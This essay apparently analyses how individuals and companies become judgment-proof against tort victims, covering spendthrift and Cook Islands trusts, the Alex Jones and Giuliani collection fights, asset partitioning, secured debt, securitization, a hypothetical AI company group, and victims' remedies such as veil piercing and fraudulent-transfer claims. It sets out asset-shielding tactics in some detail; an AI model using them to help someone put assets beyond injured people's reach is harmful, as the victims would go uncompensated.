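In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary. If it is a spendthrift trust, the beneficiary cannot sell or pledge his interest, and his creditors cannot take the property while the trustee holds it. An heir can therefore live comfortably on a trust fund while owing millions to someone he has injured.

A common defense of spendthrift trusts is that creditors could have checked what the borrower owned before lending, but tort victims have no such chance. The Mississippi Supreme Court recognized this in *Sligh v. First National Bank of Holmes County* (1997). Gene Lorance, an uninsured drunk driver, had hit Will Sligh and left him paralyzed. Sligh and his wife won a $5 million judgment, but Lorance's wealth was in spendthrift trusts that his mother had set up. The court held that public policy did not allow a beneficiary to use such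 a trust to escape liability for intentional or grossly negligent torts, and let the couple pursue the trust property.

In 1998 the Mississippi legislature passed the Family Trust Preservation Act, which restored the protection of spendthrift trusts against tort claims by later victims.

Maryland's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Duvall v. McGee* (2003). James McGee had taken part in a robbery in which Katherine Ryon was killed, and her estate won a judgment against him. McGee's mother had left $877,000 in a spendthrift trust for him. The court held that the trust's protection rested on the mother's right to decide who would benefit from her property, not on any notice to creditors. It treated the estate as an ordinary creditor, unlike a child or former spouse claiming support.

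The mother's side of this argument is stronger than it may seem, because she had injured nobody and could have spent the money or left it to someone else. If courts let tort victims collect from such trusts, a cautious parent might leave the money to a grandchild instead. But a parent who wanted to support a dangerous son would have to choose between supporting him and keeping the money from anyone he hurts, whereas Maryland's rule lets her do both.

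A creditor can try to seize money once the trustee has paid it out, but Gilles doubts that this achieves much. Many trustees can decide when and how much to pay, so they can hold back payments or pay the beneficiary's bills directly. A beneficiary who receives a check can cash it and spend the money before the creditor can seize it.

### Trusts for oneself

Under the traditional rule, nobody can create a spendthrift trust for his own benefit, but some wealthy Americans avoid this rule by using offshore trusts. The Cook Islands passed an unusually debtor-friendly law in 1984. A creditor who challenges a transfer to a trust as fraudulent has to sue there within a year of the transfer and prove the fraud beyond a reasonable doubt. If the settlor made the transfer before the accident, the creditor cannot win. When Gilles wrote in 2006, lawyers typically charged $15,000 to $30,000 to set up an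 offshore trust, and estimates put the American money in such trusts at over $1 trillion.

American courts have few ways to reach a trustee on a Pacific island, but they can pressure the settlor. Two federal appeals courts have held settlors in contempt for failing to bring the money back, after finding that they still controlled it. But jail may not work on a stubborn debtor. Because civil contempt is meant to coerce rather than punish, a court should eventually release someone who will clearly never comply.

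Some American states compete for this business. Alaska and Delaware began to allow self-settled trusts in 1997, and around twenty states now do. A court in another state may not respect such a trust. A bankruptcy trustee can also undo a transfer the debtor made to such a trust within the previous ten years, but only by showing that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor.

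Whether a trust protects savings from tort victims depends largely on when it is created. A doctor who puts her savings into a trust after a patient sues will probably lose them, because courts can reverse a transfer that leaves her unable to pay a debt she should have expected. If she instead creates a family trust at the start of her career, long before any patient is hurt, it will probably keep the money out of victims' reach.

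### Alex Jones and the Sandy Hook families

Two recent defamation cases show how these protections work against very large judgments. In the first, relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had told his audience that the shooting was staged. A Connecticut court entered a judgment of more than $1.4 billion, which was reduced to $1.25 billion on appeal. A Texas jury awarded other relatives nearly $50 million. In August 2026 a Texas appeals court cut that award to about $6 million, because most of it exceeded the state's cap on punitive damages.

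Jones filed for bankruptcy in 2022. In October 2023, Cheddar reported, Judge Christopher Lopez ruled that Jones could not use the bankruptcy to escape most of the debt, more than $1.1 billion, because of findings that his conduct was "willful and malicious". But the families still had to find assets to collect. ABC News' *What we know about the fight between conspiracist Alex Jones and Sandy* put his personal assets at about $9 million, including a $2.6 million home in the Austin area that the bankruptcy trustee could not sell. The trustee could sell his gun collection and a ranch worth about $2.8 million.

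The trustee also filed lawsuits over property in other people's names, alleging that Jones had fraudulently moved about $5 million in cash, cars and property to relatives, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Alex Jones accused of hiding money from Sandy Hook families in bankruptcy*. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy trustee sues to claw back millions in assets* describes alleged transfers to Jones's wife, his father and a family trust, and a claim to a $767,000 condominium allegedly held in another trust. Jones has denied separate accusations by the families that he hid money from them.

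As of August 2026 the families had collected nothing from Jones, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win and more than* (2026). He had surrendered his Infowars platform but was still broadcasting elsewhere and selling merchandise that brought in millions of dollars a year.

The homestead exemption explains very little of the families' difficulty in collecting. Jones's house is worth about 0.2 percent of the Connecticut judgment, and everything he was reported to own comes to less than 1 percent, so almost all of the judgment would be uncollectible for now even without exemptions. His long appeals have also kept the families from collecting, and the bankruptcy has run up large legal bills. The ruling on discharge may matter more to the families than the house, since it lets them pursue his future earnings.

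### Rudy Giuliani's two homes

In 2023 two Georgia election workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Wandrea "Shaye" Moss, won a $148 million award against Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, who had falsely accused them of helping to steal the 2020 presidential election. Giuliani filed for bankruptcy, but a judge dismissed his case the following summer and the women began trying to collect. Fortune (2024) reported that he had paid them nothing by late October 2024.

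Rudy Giuliani's total assets were probably not much more than $10 million, according to Fox 5 NY's *Rudy Giuliani settles dispute with election workers over condo, World Series rings*. A federal judge ordered him to hand over luxury watches, a Mercedes and a New York apartment worth about $5 million, and he did.

Giuliani fought harder for a condominium in Palm Beach, Florida, worth more than $3 million. New York limits its homestead exemption, but Florida's would have protected the whole condominium if it was his home. Fortune (2025) reported that Giuliani said he had moved there a year earlier, while the women's lawyers said he still treated the New York apartment as his residence. The women also wanted three or four World Series rings, but his son Andrew claimed Giuliani had given them to him in 2018.

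The parties settled in January 2025, just as a trial over the condominium and rings was due to begin, so no court decided who was right. According to KSL's *Giuliani gets to keep property, agrees to stop defaming Georgia election workers*, the women let Giuliani keep his property in exchange for compensation and a promise not to defame them again. Neither side disclosed the amount. Giuliani kept both homes, and a later court filing recorded the judgment as "fully satisfied".

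The women may have received less than $148 million, because a creditor can accept a smaller sum and declare the judgment satisfied. Nothing in Giuliani's reported finances suggests that he could have paid in full. The condominium probably still affected the result. If he had a decent chance of keeping it, the women had to weigh a certain payment against a trial that might have left them with less.

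### Are most individuals judgment-proof?

Gilles argues that most Americans without liability insurance are largely judgment-proof against any claim big enough to be worth a lawyer's time. Poor people own little, and the law protects most of what they earn. Middle-class people keep much of their wealth in houses and pensions and can discharge a debt for negligence. Rich people have more to lose, but they can afford lawyers to set up trusts.

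He supports this with estimates of what exemptions protect. In 1996 the average state exempted about $55,000 in home equity and personal property, which was roughly 77 percent of the median household's net worth in 1998. House prices and exemption limits have both risen a good deal since then, so the percentage may have changed. The comparison also leaves out pensions, and including them would make people look even better protected.

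Data on who pays tort costs provide more direct evidence. An insurance industry study estimated that personal tort liability cost Americans about $84 billion in 2003, and that uninsured and underinsured people paid only 2 percent of this from their personal assets. Companies paid over 32 percent of corporate tort costs out of their own assets.

The 2 percent figure is partly due to many defendants being insured, so it does not prove that uninsured people have nothing a plaintiff could collect. But it is consistent with lawyers' reluctance to sue uninsured people. Jones and Giuliani are not typical defendants, because they were sued for defamation. Gilles notes that people sometimes bring defamation cases for vindication, even when they do not expect to collect much.

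The strongest evidence against Gilles is that many homeowners buy more liability insurance than the law requires, which is odd if the typical homeowner has so little to lose. He accepts that middle-class households often have some property that creditors can reach, enough to make a moderate policy worth buying.

In 2004, forty-six states set the minimum liability coverage for drivers at $25,000 or less per injured person, which would cover little of the loss from a serious crash. Liability policies also almost always exclude intentional torts, so the victim of a deliberate attack usually has to collect from the attacker's own assets.

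## How can a company keep its assets apart from its liabilities?

A company has no homestead, pension or spouse, so it cannot use most of the protections that individuals have. But unlike an individual, a business can consist of as many legal persons as its owners choose to register, each with its own property and debts.

### Limited liability and entity shielding

Scholars call keeping a company's assets apart from its liabilities "asset partitioning". Hansmann and Kraakman's theory of it, from *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), has "unrivaled supremacy" among business law scholars, according to *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017).

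Limited liability protects a company's owners from the company's creditors, while entity shielding protects the company from its owners' creditors. Suppose a founder who holds 40 percent of the shares runs over a cyclist and cannot pay the damages. The cyclist may be able to take the founder's shares, but not the company's computers or the money in its bank account.

The shares give the cyclist only the rights that the founder had, and a 40 percent shareholder usually cannot force a company to liquidate. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this strong entity shielding. Partnerships have a weak form, in which the firm's own creditors come first but a partner's personal creditors can still force a liquidation. Charities have a complete form, in which personal creditors get nothing from the organization. Hansmann and Kraakman put spendthrift trusts in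 the same class.

Limited liability is much better known, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider entity shielding more important, because businesses could largely manage without a law of limited liability. Before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855, many English companies put "Limited" after their names and wrote clauses into their contracts that let creditors collect only from the company. A court upheld such a clause in 1852. Entity shielding is harder to create by contract. Ten partners who tried would each need a waiver from every mortgage lender and credit card company they dealt with. A partner who skipped the waivers would get cheaper personal loans at the others' expense, and the others would struggle to find out.

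But only the law can protect shareholders from a tort victim, who has signed no contract with the company. Hansmann and Kraakman call limited liability in tort "a doctrine of very dubious efficiency" and think it is a historical accident from a time when tort claims rarely bankrupted companies. Shareholders have not always had full protection. From 1849 to 1931, someone who held 5 percent of a California corporation was liable for 5 percent of any debts it could not pay.

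### Why ordinary businesses partition

Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company that runs hotels and owns oil fields. A firm that supplies the hotels with linen on credit knows the hotel trade but little about oil. If one company owns both businesses, trouble in the oil fields could leave the linen bill unpaid, so the supplier charges more to cover a risk it cannot judge. If a parent company puts each business into its own subsidiary, the supplier has to monitor only the hotels. Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, distinguish this internal partitioning from external partitioning, which separates a company from its investors.

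Internal partitioning makes each subsidiary more likely to go bankrupt than the combined company would be, because profits from the hotels no longer automatically cover losses in the oil business. The parent may also be tempted to take cash out of a struggling subsidiary before its creditors can act.

The savings go to creditors who choose whom to deal with, and to the owners, who get cheaper credit. People injured in a refinery fire get none of the savings, and they lose the hotels as a source of payment.

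### Secured debt

LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* argues that companies could use these ordinary legal tools to escape liability almost entirely. The most common method among small businesses is to borrow more against their property than a forced sale would raise. Suppose a delivery company owes a bank $75,000, secured by vans that are worth $100,000 but would fetch only $70,000 at a sheriff's sale. A woman injured by one of its drivers wins a judgment and asks the sheriff to seize the vans, but the bank has first claim on them, so a sale would leave nothing for her.

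The bank may be able to stop her, because several courts have held that once a secured loan is in default, the lender's right to take the property comes ahead of the sheriff's. If the sale does go ahead, the company's owners can set up a new company to buy the vans, often cheaply, because hardly anyone else knows enough about them to bid. The woman's judgment is then against the old company, which owns nothing. To outbid the owners, she would have to pay the bank $75,000 in cash for vans whose value she may not know.

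In a common variation, the bank buys the property itself and passes it to the new company by prior agreement. One lawyer told LoPucki that this was how 80 percent of financially distressed businesses with less than $3 million in assets resolved their difficulties.

The delivery company can also file for Chapter 11 and keep driving the vans. If it owes the bank more than the court thinks the vans are worth, the court can approve a plan that pays the woman nothing. The company then leaves bankruptcy owing about as much as its property is worth, so it will have nothing left to pay the next victim either.

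LoPucki supports this with figures on American bankruptcy liquidations. Unsecured creditors received something in most of the early cases, but in only 20 percent of cases by 1976 and 5 percent by 1991–92. He blames the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, widely adopted by states in the 1960s, that made it easy for a business to pledge nearly everything it owned as collateral. The Code probably explains part of the decline, but a change in the mix of household and business cases could also have lowered the figures.

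### Parents and subsidiaries

Lenders rarely require collateral from large companies with good credit. When such a company makes itself judgment-proof, it usually does so by having another company own the valuable property.

LoPucki's example has two companies, Operations and Finance. Suppose Operations makes ladders and sells them to shops on credit. It sells the shops' unpaid bills to Finance, its subsidiary, which borrows from a bank to pay for them. Operations then distributes its spare cash to its shareholders. A man falls off a defective ladder and wins a judgment against Operations, which owns little except its shares in Finance. He can take those shares, but a company pays its creditors before its shareholders, so the bank comes ahead of him even though it holds no collateral. If Finance holds $50 million of bills and owes the bank $48 million, the shares are worth at most $2 million.

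Courts can ignore the boundary between two companies but seldom do. In *NLRB v. Fullerton Transfer & Storage* (1990), the owners of a trucking business had split it into one company to hire the drivers, one to own the trucks and one to own the land. The National Labor Relations Board had won an order for back pay against the company that hired the drivers, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce it against the other two.

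How much creditors recover can depend heavily on which company in a group owes them money. In a study of 43 large bankruptcy reorganizations in the 1980s, LoPucki and William Whitford found nine in which unsecured creditors of different companies in the same group recovered substantially different shares of their claims. Still, LoPucki accepts that splitting a business into a parent and a subsidiary is rarely enough to make it completely judgment-proof, because the operating company usually keeps some assets.

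### Securitization

In a securitization, a company sells assets that produce income, such as loans or unpaid customer bills, to a new company created for the purpose. The new company gets the money to buy them by selling bonds, and repays the investors from the income.

Schwarcz's *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring* explains how lawyers protect the new company from the seller's creditors. The company's rules require independent directors to consent before it can file for bankruptcy. It takes on no creditors except the bondholders, so nobody else can force it into bankruptcy. It keeps its affairs separate from the seller's so that a court will not merge the two. The lawyers also structure the transfer so that a bankruptcy court will treat it as a genuine sale.

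LoPucki imagines an extreme case in which the oil company Exxon sells everything it owns in this way, rents it all back and pays the proceeds to its shareholders. Its refineries run exactly as before, but other companies now own them. If a victim wins a judgment against Exxon and has the sheriff seize a refinery, she may owe its owner damages. She could try to recover the money from the shareholders, but there may be tens of thousands of them, each liable only for what they received, and after four years it is probably too late to sue.

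The scheme depends on the payment to shareholders. Until Exxon pays them, it holds cash equal to the value of what it sold, and creditors can seize cash more easily than a refinery. LoPucki concedes that few securitizations of his time ended with such a payment. Companies mostly used the money to replace more expensive loans or to expand.

### Exemptions and foreign havens

LoPucki's remaining strategies are mainly for individuals. Exemptions can protect more when combined with debt. Suppose a man owns a $600,000 jet, owes a friendly lender $600,000 on it, and may exempt $5,000 of any property he chooses. Because of the loan, a sale would bring his victim nothing. If he applies the exemption to the jet, she also cannot have it seized, so she cannot use that threat to make him settle.

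LoPucki's foreign havens are places that host offshore trusts. He shows that such a trust can protect even property that stays in the United States. If a doctor transfers a house and a medical practice to a trust in the Cook Islands, a patient with a judgment against the doctor might persuade an American court to disregard the trust. But before that happens, the trustee can borrow against the property or sell it and move the money abroad. If threatened with jail, the doctor can then leave the country and negotiate a settlement from abroad.

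In *Corporate judgment proofing*, a reply to LoPucki, White objects that neither strategy has much to do with business. That seems right for an AI laboratory with employees and data centers in the United States, but not for a lone developer.

### An invented AI group

Suppose the same investors own three companies. The model company owns the finished AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The chip company owns the computers, which it bought with a bank loan. The service company sells the AI system to the public. It rents computing time from the chip company and pays the model company for a license to the weights.

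| Company | What it owns | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Weights worth $600 million | Nothing |
| Chip company | Chips worth $500 million | $400 million, secured on the chips |
| Service company | $30 million in cash and unpaid customer bills | Damages to victims |

The service company's AI agent injures many people, and a court awards them $200 million. If we ignore insurance, legal costs and other creditors, the victims collect $30 million, or 15 cents on the dollar. They cannot sell the company's license if the contract ends it when the company becomes insolvent.

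If one company owned everything, the bank would take $400 million from the chips, and the remaining $730 million would more than cover the victims' claims. The whole $170 million shortfall therefore comes from partitioning.

Limited liability prevents the victims from making the investors pay. Without it, the victims would be creditors of the investors and could take their shares in the model company, but entity shielding would still prevent them from directly taking the company's property, including the weights.

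The effect of partitioning depends on the size of the damages and what the assets would sell for. In the last row of the next table, the weights sell for only $50 million and the chips for $350 million. If one company owned everything, the bank would be $50 million short and would share the remaining assets with the victims.

| Damages and asset values | Victims collect from one company | Victims collect with three companies |
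|---|---|---|
| $200 million, normal values | $200 million | $30 million |
| $2 billion, normal values | $730 million | $30 million |
| $200 million, after a collapse in values | $64 million | $30 million |

If damages are $2 billion, partitioning accounts for $700 million of the unpaid damages, and the other $1.27 billion would go unpaid however the investors had arranged the business. Partitioning also matters less if asset values collapse, which is plausible because there may be few buyers for a model that has just injured thousands of people.

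How much the victims could collect also depends on how the group is structured and run. If the service company owned the chip company, as Operations owns Finance in LoPucki's example, the victims could take those shares, which are normally worth $100 million after the loan. If the service company had paid its sister companies more than a fair price for the chips and the license, the victims could ask a court to recover the excess as a fraudulent transfer. They might also be able to show that the model company was careless in training the model, in which case it would owe them damages directly and they could collect from its $600 million.

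### What the arrangement costs the group

The investors have to keep three sets of accounts and set defensible prices for the license and the computing time. They may also find it harder to borrow. The chip company repays its loan out of rent from the service company, which has only $30 million and faces all the lawsuits. A careful bank would charge more for that risk or ask the model company to guarantee the loan. A guarantee would let the bank collect from the model company if the chip company defaulted, but the victims still could not collect from the model company. A large business customer might demand a similar promise before relying on the service.

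The arrangement also makes the group fragile. A combined company could pay $200 million and carry on, but the service company cannot. If it closes, the rent stops, the chip company may default on its loan, and the model company loses its only customer. The investors might pay the victims $170 million themselves rather than risk a business worth $730 million. This gives the victims some bargaining power, though less if the investors could quickly set up a new service company with the same staff and a new license.

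### Who owns the chips that real developers use?

Leading AI developers depend on much hardware they do not own. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of financial filings from July 2026, describes a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of data-center capacity in Kentucky from a subsidiary of TeraWulf, with delivery due in 2027 and 2028. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

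A victim with a judgment against Anthropic could not force a sale of the leased chips, because they belong to the vehicle. Broadcom's guarantee would not help her, since it covers the vehicle's debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the vehicle would become an unsecured creditor of Anthropic and compete with her for whatever the company owned.

But if Anthropic had instead borrowed $35 billion and bought the chips itself, the lenders would almost certainly have taken security over them. The victim could then have collected only from any value above the loan, and chips lose value quickly. The lease therefore probably leaves her little worse off than the loan would have.

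There is also a good financing reason for such a vehicle. It resembles project finance, in which a separate company borrows to build a power plant or toll road and repays the loan from the income. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that the separation lets lenders assess the project without worrying about the sponsor's other debts. A lender to the chip vehicle can likewise focus on the chips, the lease and Broadcom's guarantee. Nothing in Cape Fear Advisors' account suggests that anyone designed the vehicle with tort victims in mind.

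The same filings give some reason to doubt that Anthropic is structured like the invented group. They name the same company, Anthropic PBC, as the tenant in Kentucky, the defendant in a copyright class action, and the company whose preferred shares one investment fund has exposure to. In the invented group, the company facing lawsuits would own very little, and investors would put their money elsewhere. But this doesn't establish which legal entity owns Anthropic's model weights.

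### Do companies partition to avoid paying victims?

The best-known evidence that companies separate their assets from their liabilities comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. A large manufacturer can leave the hazardous part of production to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins examined how small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, and found that greater exposure to liability was associated with more small firms entering hazardous industries.

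This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because small firms can multiply for many reasons and a count of new firms does not show who founded them or why. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of pollution releases under state laws, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. The mechanism that Ringleb and Wiggins describe also depends on a long delay before harm comes to light. An AI agent's victim may learn of the injury within a day, which leaves the company less time to disappear, although a lawsuit can still take years.

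White looked at large companies instead. He used Compustat, a database of the accounts of almost all American public companies, to examine their secured debt, their assets relative to their liabilities, and whether they carried insurance. He concluded that LoPucki's story was "fictional" and that judgment-proofing was unlikely ever to become a serious problem in the United States.

LoPucki answered in *Virtual Judgment Proofing* (1998). Part of the disagreement is about definitions. LoPucki includes "soft" judgment-proofing, in which a victim can collect a substantial sum but less than the full judgment, so even a company with healthy accounts can count as judgment-proof. Public companies normally publish consolidated accounts, which combine the figures for a parent and its subsidiaries. These accounts are good evidence that a group has assets, but they cannot show whether the company a victim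 would sue has any. The invented AI group would look healthy if one parent owned all three companies and published combined figures.

White deliberately says little about private companies because he thinks few of them can cause enough harm to matter much to society. That view was reasonable for a trucking firm in the 1990s but is less convincing for AI, because a small company can sell an agent to millions of people, and a flaw in it could injure many of them at once.

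Schwarcz raises a different objection in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999). He distinguishes deals between unrelated companies from deals within a corporate group. An unrelated buyer pays full value, so the seller becomes judgment-proof only if it later gives the money away. Two unrelated companies could in theory conspire to cheat future victims and share the gain, but Schwarcz thinks this would rarely be worth it because the company that helped would risk taxes, bad publicity and even criminal liability.

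Deals within a group are easier to abuse, because only the controlling company has to benefit. Schwarcz answers that courts have long policed such deals under bankruptcy, corporate, tort and criminal law, and that the likely penalties outweigh the benefits. But he admits that related companies are more willing to take risks, so he cannot predict from theory alone how common these structures will become. He relies instead on data, which he says confirm that the structures are unlikely to spread.

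Schwarcz's argument is therefore stronger for Anthropic's chip lease than for the invented group. The lease involves several large companies, each with its own interests and reputation to protect. In the invented group, the same investors are on both sides of every contract. Whether they keep the benefit depends on how willing courts are to interfere.

LoPucki and Schwarcz also disagree about why securitization makes borrowing cheaper. LoPucki suspects that investors accept a lower return because they won't have to share the assets with tort victims if the company fails. If so, the company saves money at the victims' expense. Schwarcz emphasizes that investors can judge a pool of customer bills more easily than a whole business, which is a real saving that harms nobody. Both effects can occur in the same deal, since the separation that lets investors avoid studying the company also protects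 them from its victims' claims. A low interest rate is therefore poor evidence of why a company chose the structure.

None of this shows that large companies were escaping liability in the 1990s. LoPucki wrote that few had become entirely judgment-proof, and he thought culture was holding them back. A company that openly put its assets beyond victims' reach might face consumer boycotts and hostile judges. He predicted that these inhibitions would weaken as computers made the record-keeping cheaper and more competitors adopted the structures. White and Schwarcz expected the barriers to last. Their evidence is now more than 25 years old, and it comes from companies that mostly owned the equipment they used.

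## When can victims reach past the company that harmed them?

In the hypothetical AI group, victims with $200 million in judgments could collect only $30 million, while two sister companies held property worth $700 million after the bank loan. The victims have several legal routes to that property. Some require proof that the owners abused the corporate form, and others require proof that a richer company itself did something wrong.

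### The taxi companies with two cabs each

The best-known route is veil piercing, in which a court makes shareholders or a parent company pay a company's debts. A common teaching example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1966. A taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. Its owner, Seon Cab Corporation, had two cabs and allegedly carried only the legally required $10,000 of insurance on each. William Carlton held shares in ten such companies. Walkovszky sued the companies and Carlton personally, alleging that the ten operated as a single business with shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

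Five of the seven judges held that the complaint against Carlton was inadequate. They agreed that courts could pierce the veil "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity", but they thought Walkovszky had confused two claims. If the ten companies were really one business, that business would owe the damages, and Walkovszky could collect from the other nine companies. To collect from Carlton himself, he had to allege that Carlton was doing business as an individual, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

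The majority refused to hold the owner personally liable just because his company had little capital. Doing so would also have exposed thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company with the minimum insurance. If the $10,000 minimum was too little to protect the public, the majority thought the legislature should raise it.

Judge Keating dissented. On his reading of the facts, the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and then drained the income. He would have held a shareholder liable for taking part in such a business if its capital could not cover liabilities that were certain to arise. He relied partly on *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a California case about a girl who drowned in a public pool run by a company that never had substantial assets. His rule would have spared owners whose company lost its money through bad luck or could not afford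 more insurance.

Walkovszky then amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the others ran the fleet as individuals. Four of five judges on the New York Appellate Division let the claim proceed in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968). Carlton's protection therefore depended on facts about how he ran the business, which a plaintiff usually cannot see before suing.

A judgment against the other nine companies might not have been worth much anyway. Keating noted that their cabs were apparently mortgaged and that city law protected their valuable taxi medallions, the licenses to operate, from creditors. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York fleets that still worked in much the same way in the 1990s, thirty years later. Their owners had split them into companies with two or three medallions each. A medallion was worth about $275,000, but the owner had often borrowed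 so much against it that little was left for a victim who tried to seize it.

### How often do courts pierce the veil?

Thompson, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), made the first large count of these decisions. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015), in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, sampled 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 and pooled them with two earlier studies that used nearly the same method. The table compares the pooled figures with Thompson's.

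| Type of case | Pierced, Thompson's cases (to 1985) | Pierced, pooled cases (after 1985) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40.2% | 32.5% |
| Contract claims | 42.0% | 31.2% |
| Tort claims | 31.0% | 21.0% |
| One individual shareholder | 49.6% | 38.7% |
| Parent company | 36.8% | 20.4% |
| Sister company | 41.5% | 35.0% |
| Public shareholders | 0 of 9 cases | 0 of 13 cases |

The low figure for tort claims is surprising, because accident victims, unlike lenders, cannot ask for a guarantee beforehand. The gap probably arises in part because lenders and suppliers can often claim that the owners misled them. When courts in the pooled cases found misrepresentation, they pierced the corporate veil about 90 percent of the time. An accident victim has usually never heard of the company, so nobody has misled him about its finances.

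But scholars disagree about whether courts pierce the corporate veil less often in tort cases than in contract cases. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen report that Peter Oh, who counted fraud claims separately, found courts piercing in 53 percent of tort cases and 46 percent of contract cases over a comparable period. In *Disputing Limited Liability*, Boyd and Hoffman (2010) doubt that these categories are reliable, because most complaints make several kinds of claim at once.

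Boyd and Hoffman also object to counting written opinions, because as few as 3 percent of federal trial judges' decisions come with one. They instead followed complaints filed in federal courts between 2000 and 2005. Companies with few employees were more likely to lose motions about veil piercing than companies with many.

The 21 percent figure leaves out strong claims that settled and weak ones that no lawyer would bring, so it does not mean that one tort victim in five can collect from a shareholder. The cases are better evidence of which shareholders are protected. In 22 cases across the two sets, no court pierced the veil to reach public shareholders, so people who own stock in a listed AI company face very little risk of having to pay its victims.

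The studies also report that courts pierced in 88 percent of the pooled cases where they found that a company had too little capital. Judges may be more inclined to mention thin capital once they have decided to pierce, and the studies record every factor a judge mentioned, which could explain why the figure seems to contradict *Walkovszky*. A victim who can prove only thin capital should not expect to win 88 percent of the time.

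### A parent's own wrongdoing

A victim does not need to pierce the corporate veil if the parent company itself did something wrong. The leading authority is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the federal government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up waste from a subsidiary's chemical plant. The Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it actively participated in and controlled its subsidiary's operations. Cannon and Michaels (2003) explain in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* that the government could either pierce the veil, making the parent answer for what the subsidiary did, or show that the parent had itself operated the plant.

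For the second route, the Court asked whether the parent ran the facility, not whether it ran the subsidiary. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* quotes the Court as saying that an operator must direct work connected with pollution, such as the disposal of waste. The same people often serve as directors of both companies, and the Court accepted that they can "change hats". Judges presume that such a person is acting for the subsidiary when making decisions about its business. The presumption does not apply to someone who has no job at the subsidiary. In *Bestfoods*, a manager who worked only for the parent had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs, and the Court sent the case back to the lower courts to examine his role.

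*Bestfoods* interpreted a hazardous waste statute, but its principle that a company is liable for its own wrongs applies generally. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed the parent company's budget cuts. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could not be liable merely for setting a budget, but could be if it imposed a budget strategy and gave specific directions that disregarded its subsidiary's interests and made injury foreseeable.

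A technology company that owns an AI subsidiary is acting as an ordinary owner when it chooses the subsidiary's directors and approves its spending. But if the parent's own safety team tests a model and clears it for release, a victim can argue that the parent itself was negligent. Winning would give the victim a claim on the parent's assets without having to show that the subsidiary was a sham. The victim would still have to prove that the parent was careless and that this caused the harm, and there appears to be no count of how often such claims succeed.

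### Undoing a transfer

Sometimes the company that caused the harm once had enough money to pay its victims but gave it away. In *Walkovszky*, the plaintiff's lawyer claimed the owners had "milked" assets out of the taxi companies. The majority called the claim premature, but said that if Walkovszky won a judgment against the company, he could sue to recover property the owners had wrongly distributed.

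Most states let creditors undo such transfers under the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or an earlier version of it. A creditor can win in either of two ways:

- **Actual fraud.** The debtor made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor. Since few debtors admit this, courts look for signs such as a transfer to an insider, secrecy, or a pending lawsuit.
- **Constructive fraud.** The debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value and was left in poor financial shape. The creditor does not have to prove any bad intention.

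Whether victims can recover money that a company has transferred away depends heavily on when it made the transfer. Suppose a software company with $100 million pays its shareholders a dividend of $90 million, and its product causes $50 million of injuries. If the injuries came first, the dividend left the company unable to pay a debt it already owed. The victims can probably recover enough from the shareholders to cover their losses, whatever the directors intended.

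If the company paid the dividend two years before anyone was hurt, it may have been solvent at the time. The victims must then show that the directors intended to defraud future creditors, that the remaining $10 million was unreasonably small for the company's business, or that the directors should have expected the company to take on debts it could not pay. A history of near misses would help them. If the victims sue six years after the dividend, they are probably too late, because the usual limit is four years. A creditor who discovers an intentional fraud later may get an extra year.

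*Tronox v. Kerr-McGee* shows that a large claim can succeed. Kerr-McGee, an oil company, had accumulated liabilities for pollution and injuries over decades. It moved its valuable oil and gas business to a new parent company and left the old liabilities with a chemicals business, which it spun off as Tronox. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. In 2013 a bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had acted with intent to hinder creditors and had left Tronox with too little capital. He treated steps taken in 2002 and 2005 as a single scheme, so the time limit did not bar claims over the earlier ones. Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, settled for $5.15 billion.

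The Kerr-McGee case was unusually favorable to creditors because the company already had the liabilities when it moved the oil business. A start-up that puts its property in a separate company on its first day has no victims yet, and the company that is later sued may never have owned the property. If so, it made no transfer for a court to undo.

### When a buyer inherits the claims

When a company buys another company's shares, the acquired company keeps its debts. A company that buys only the assets normally does not take on the seller's debts. Courts traditionally make exceptions in four cases: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale amounts to a merger, the buyer merely continues the seller under a new name, or the sale was designed to escape liability.

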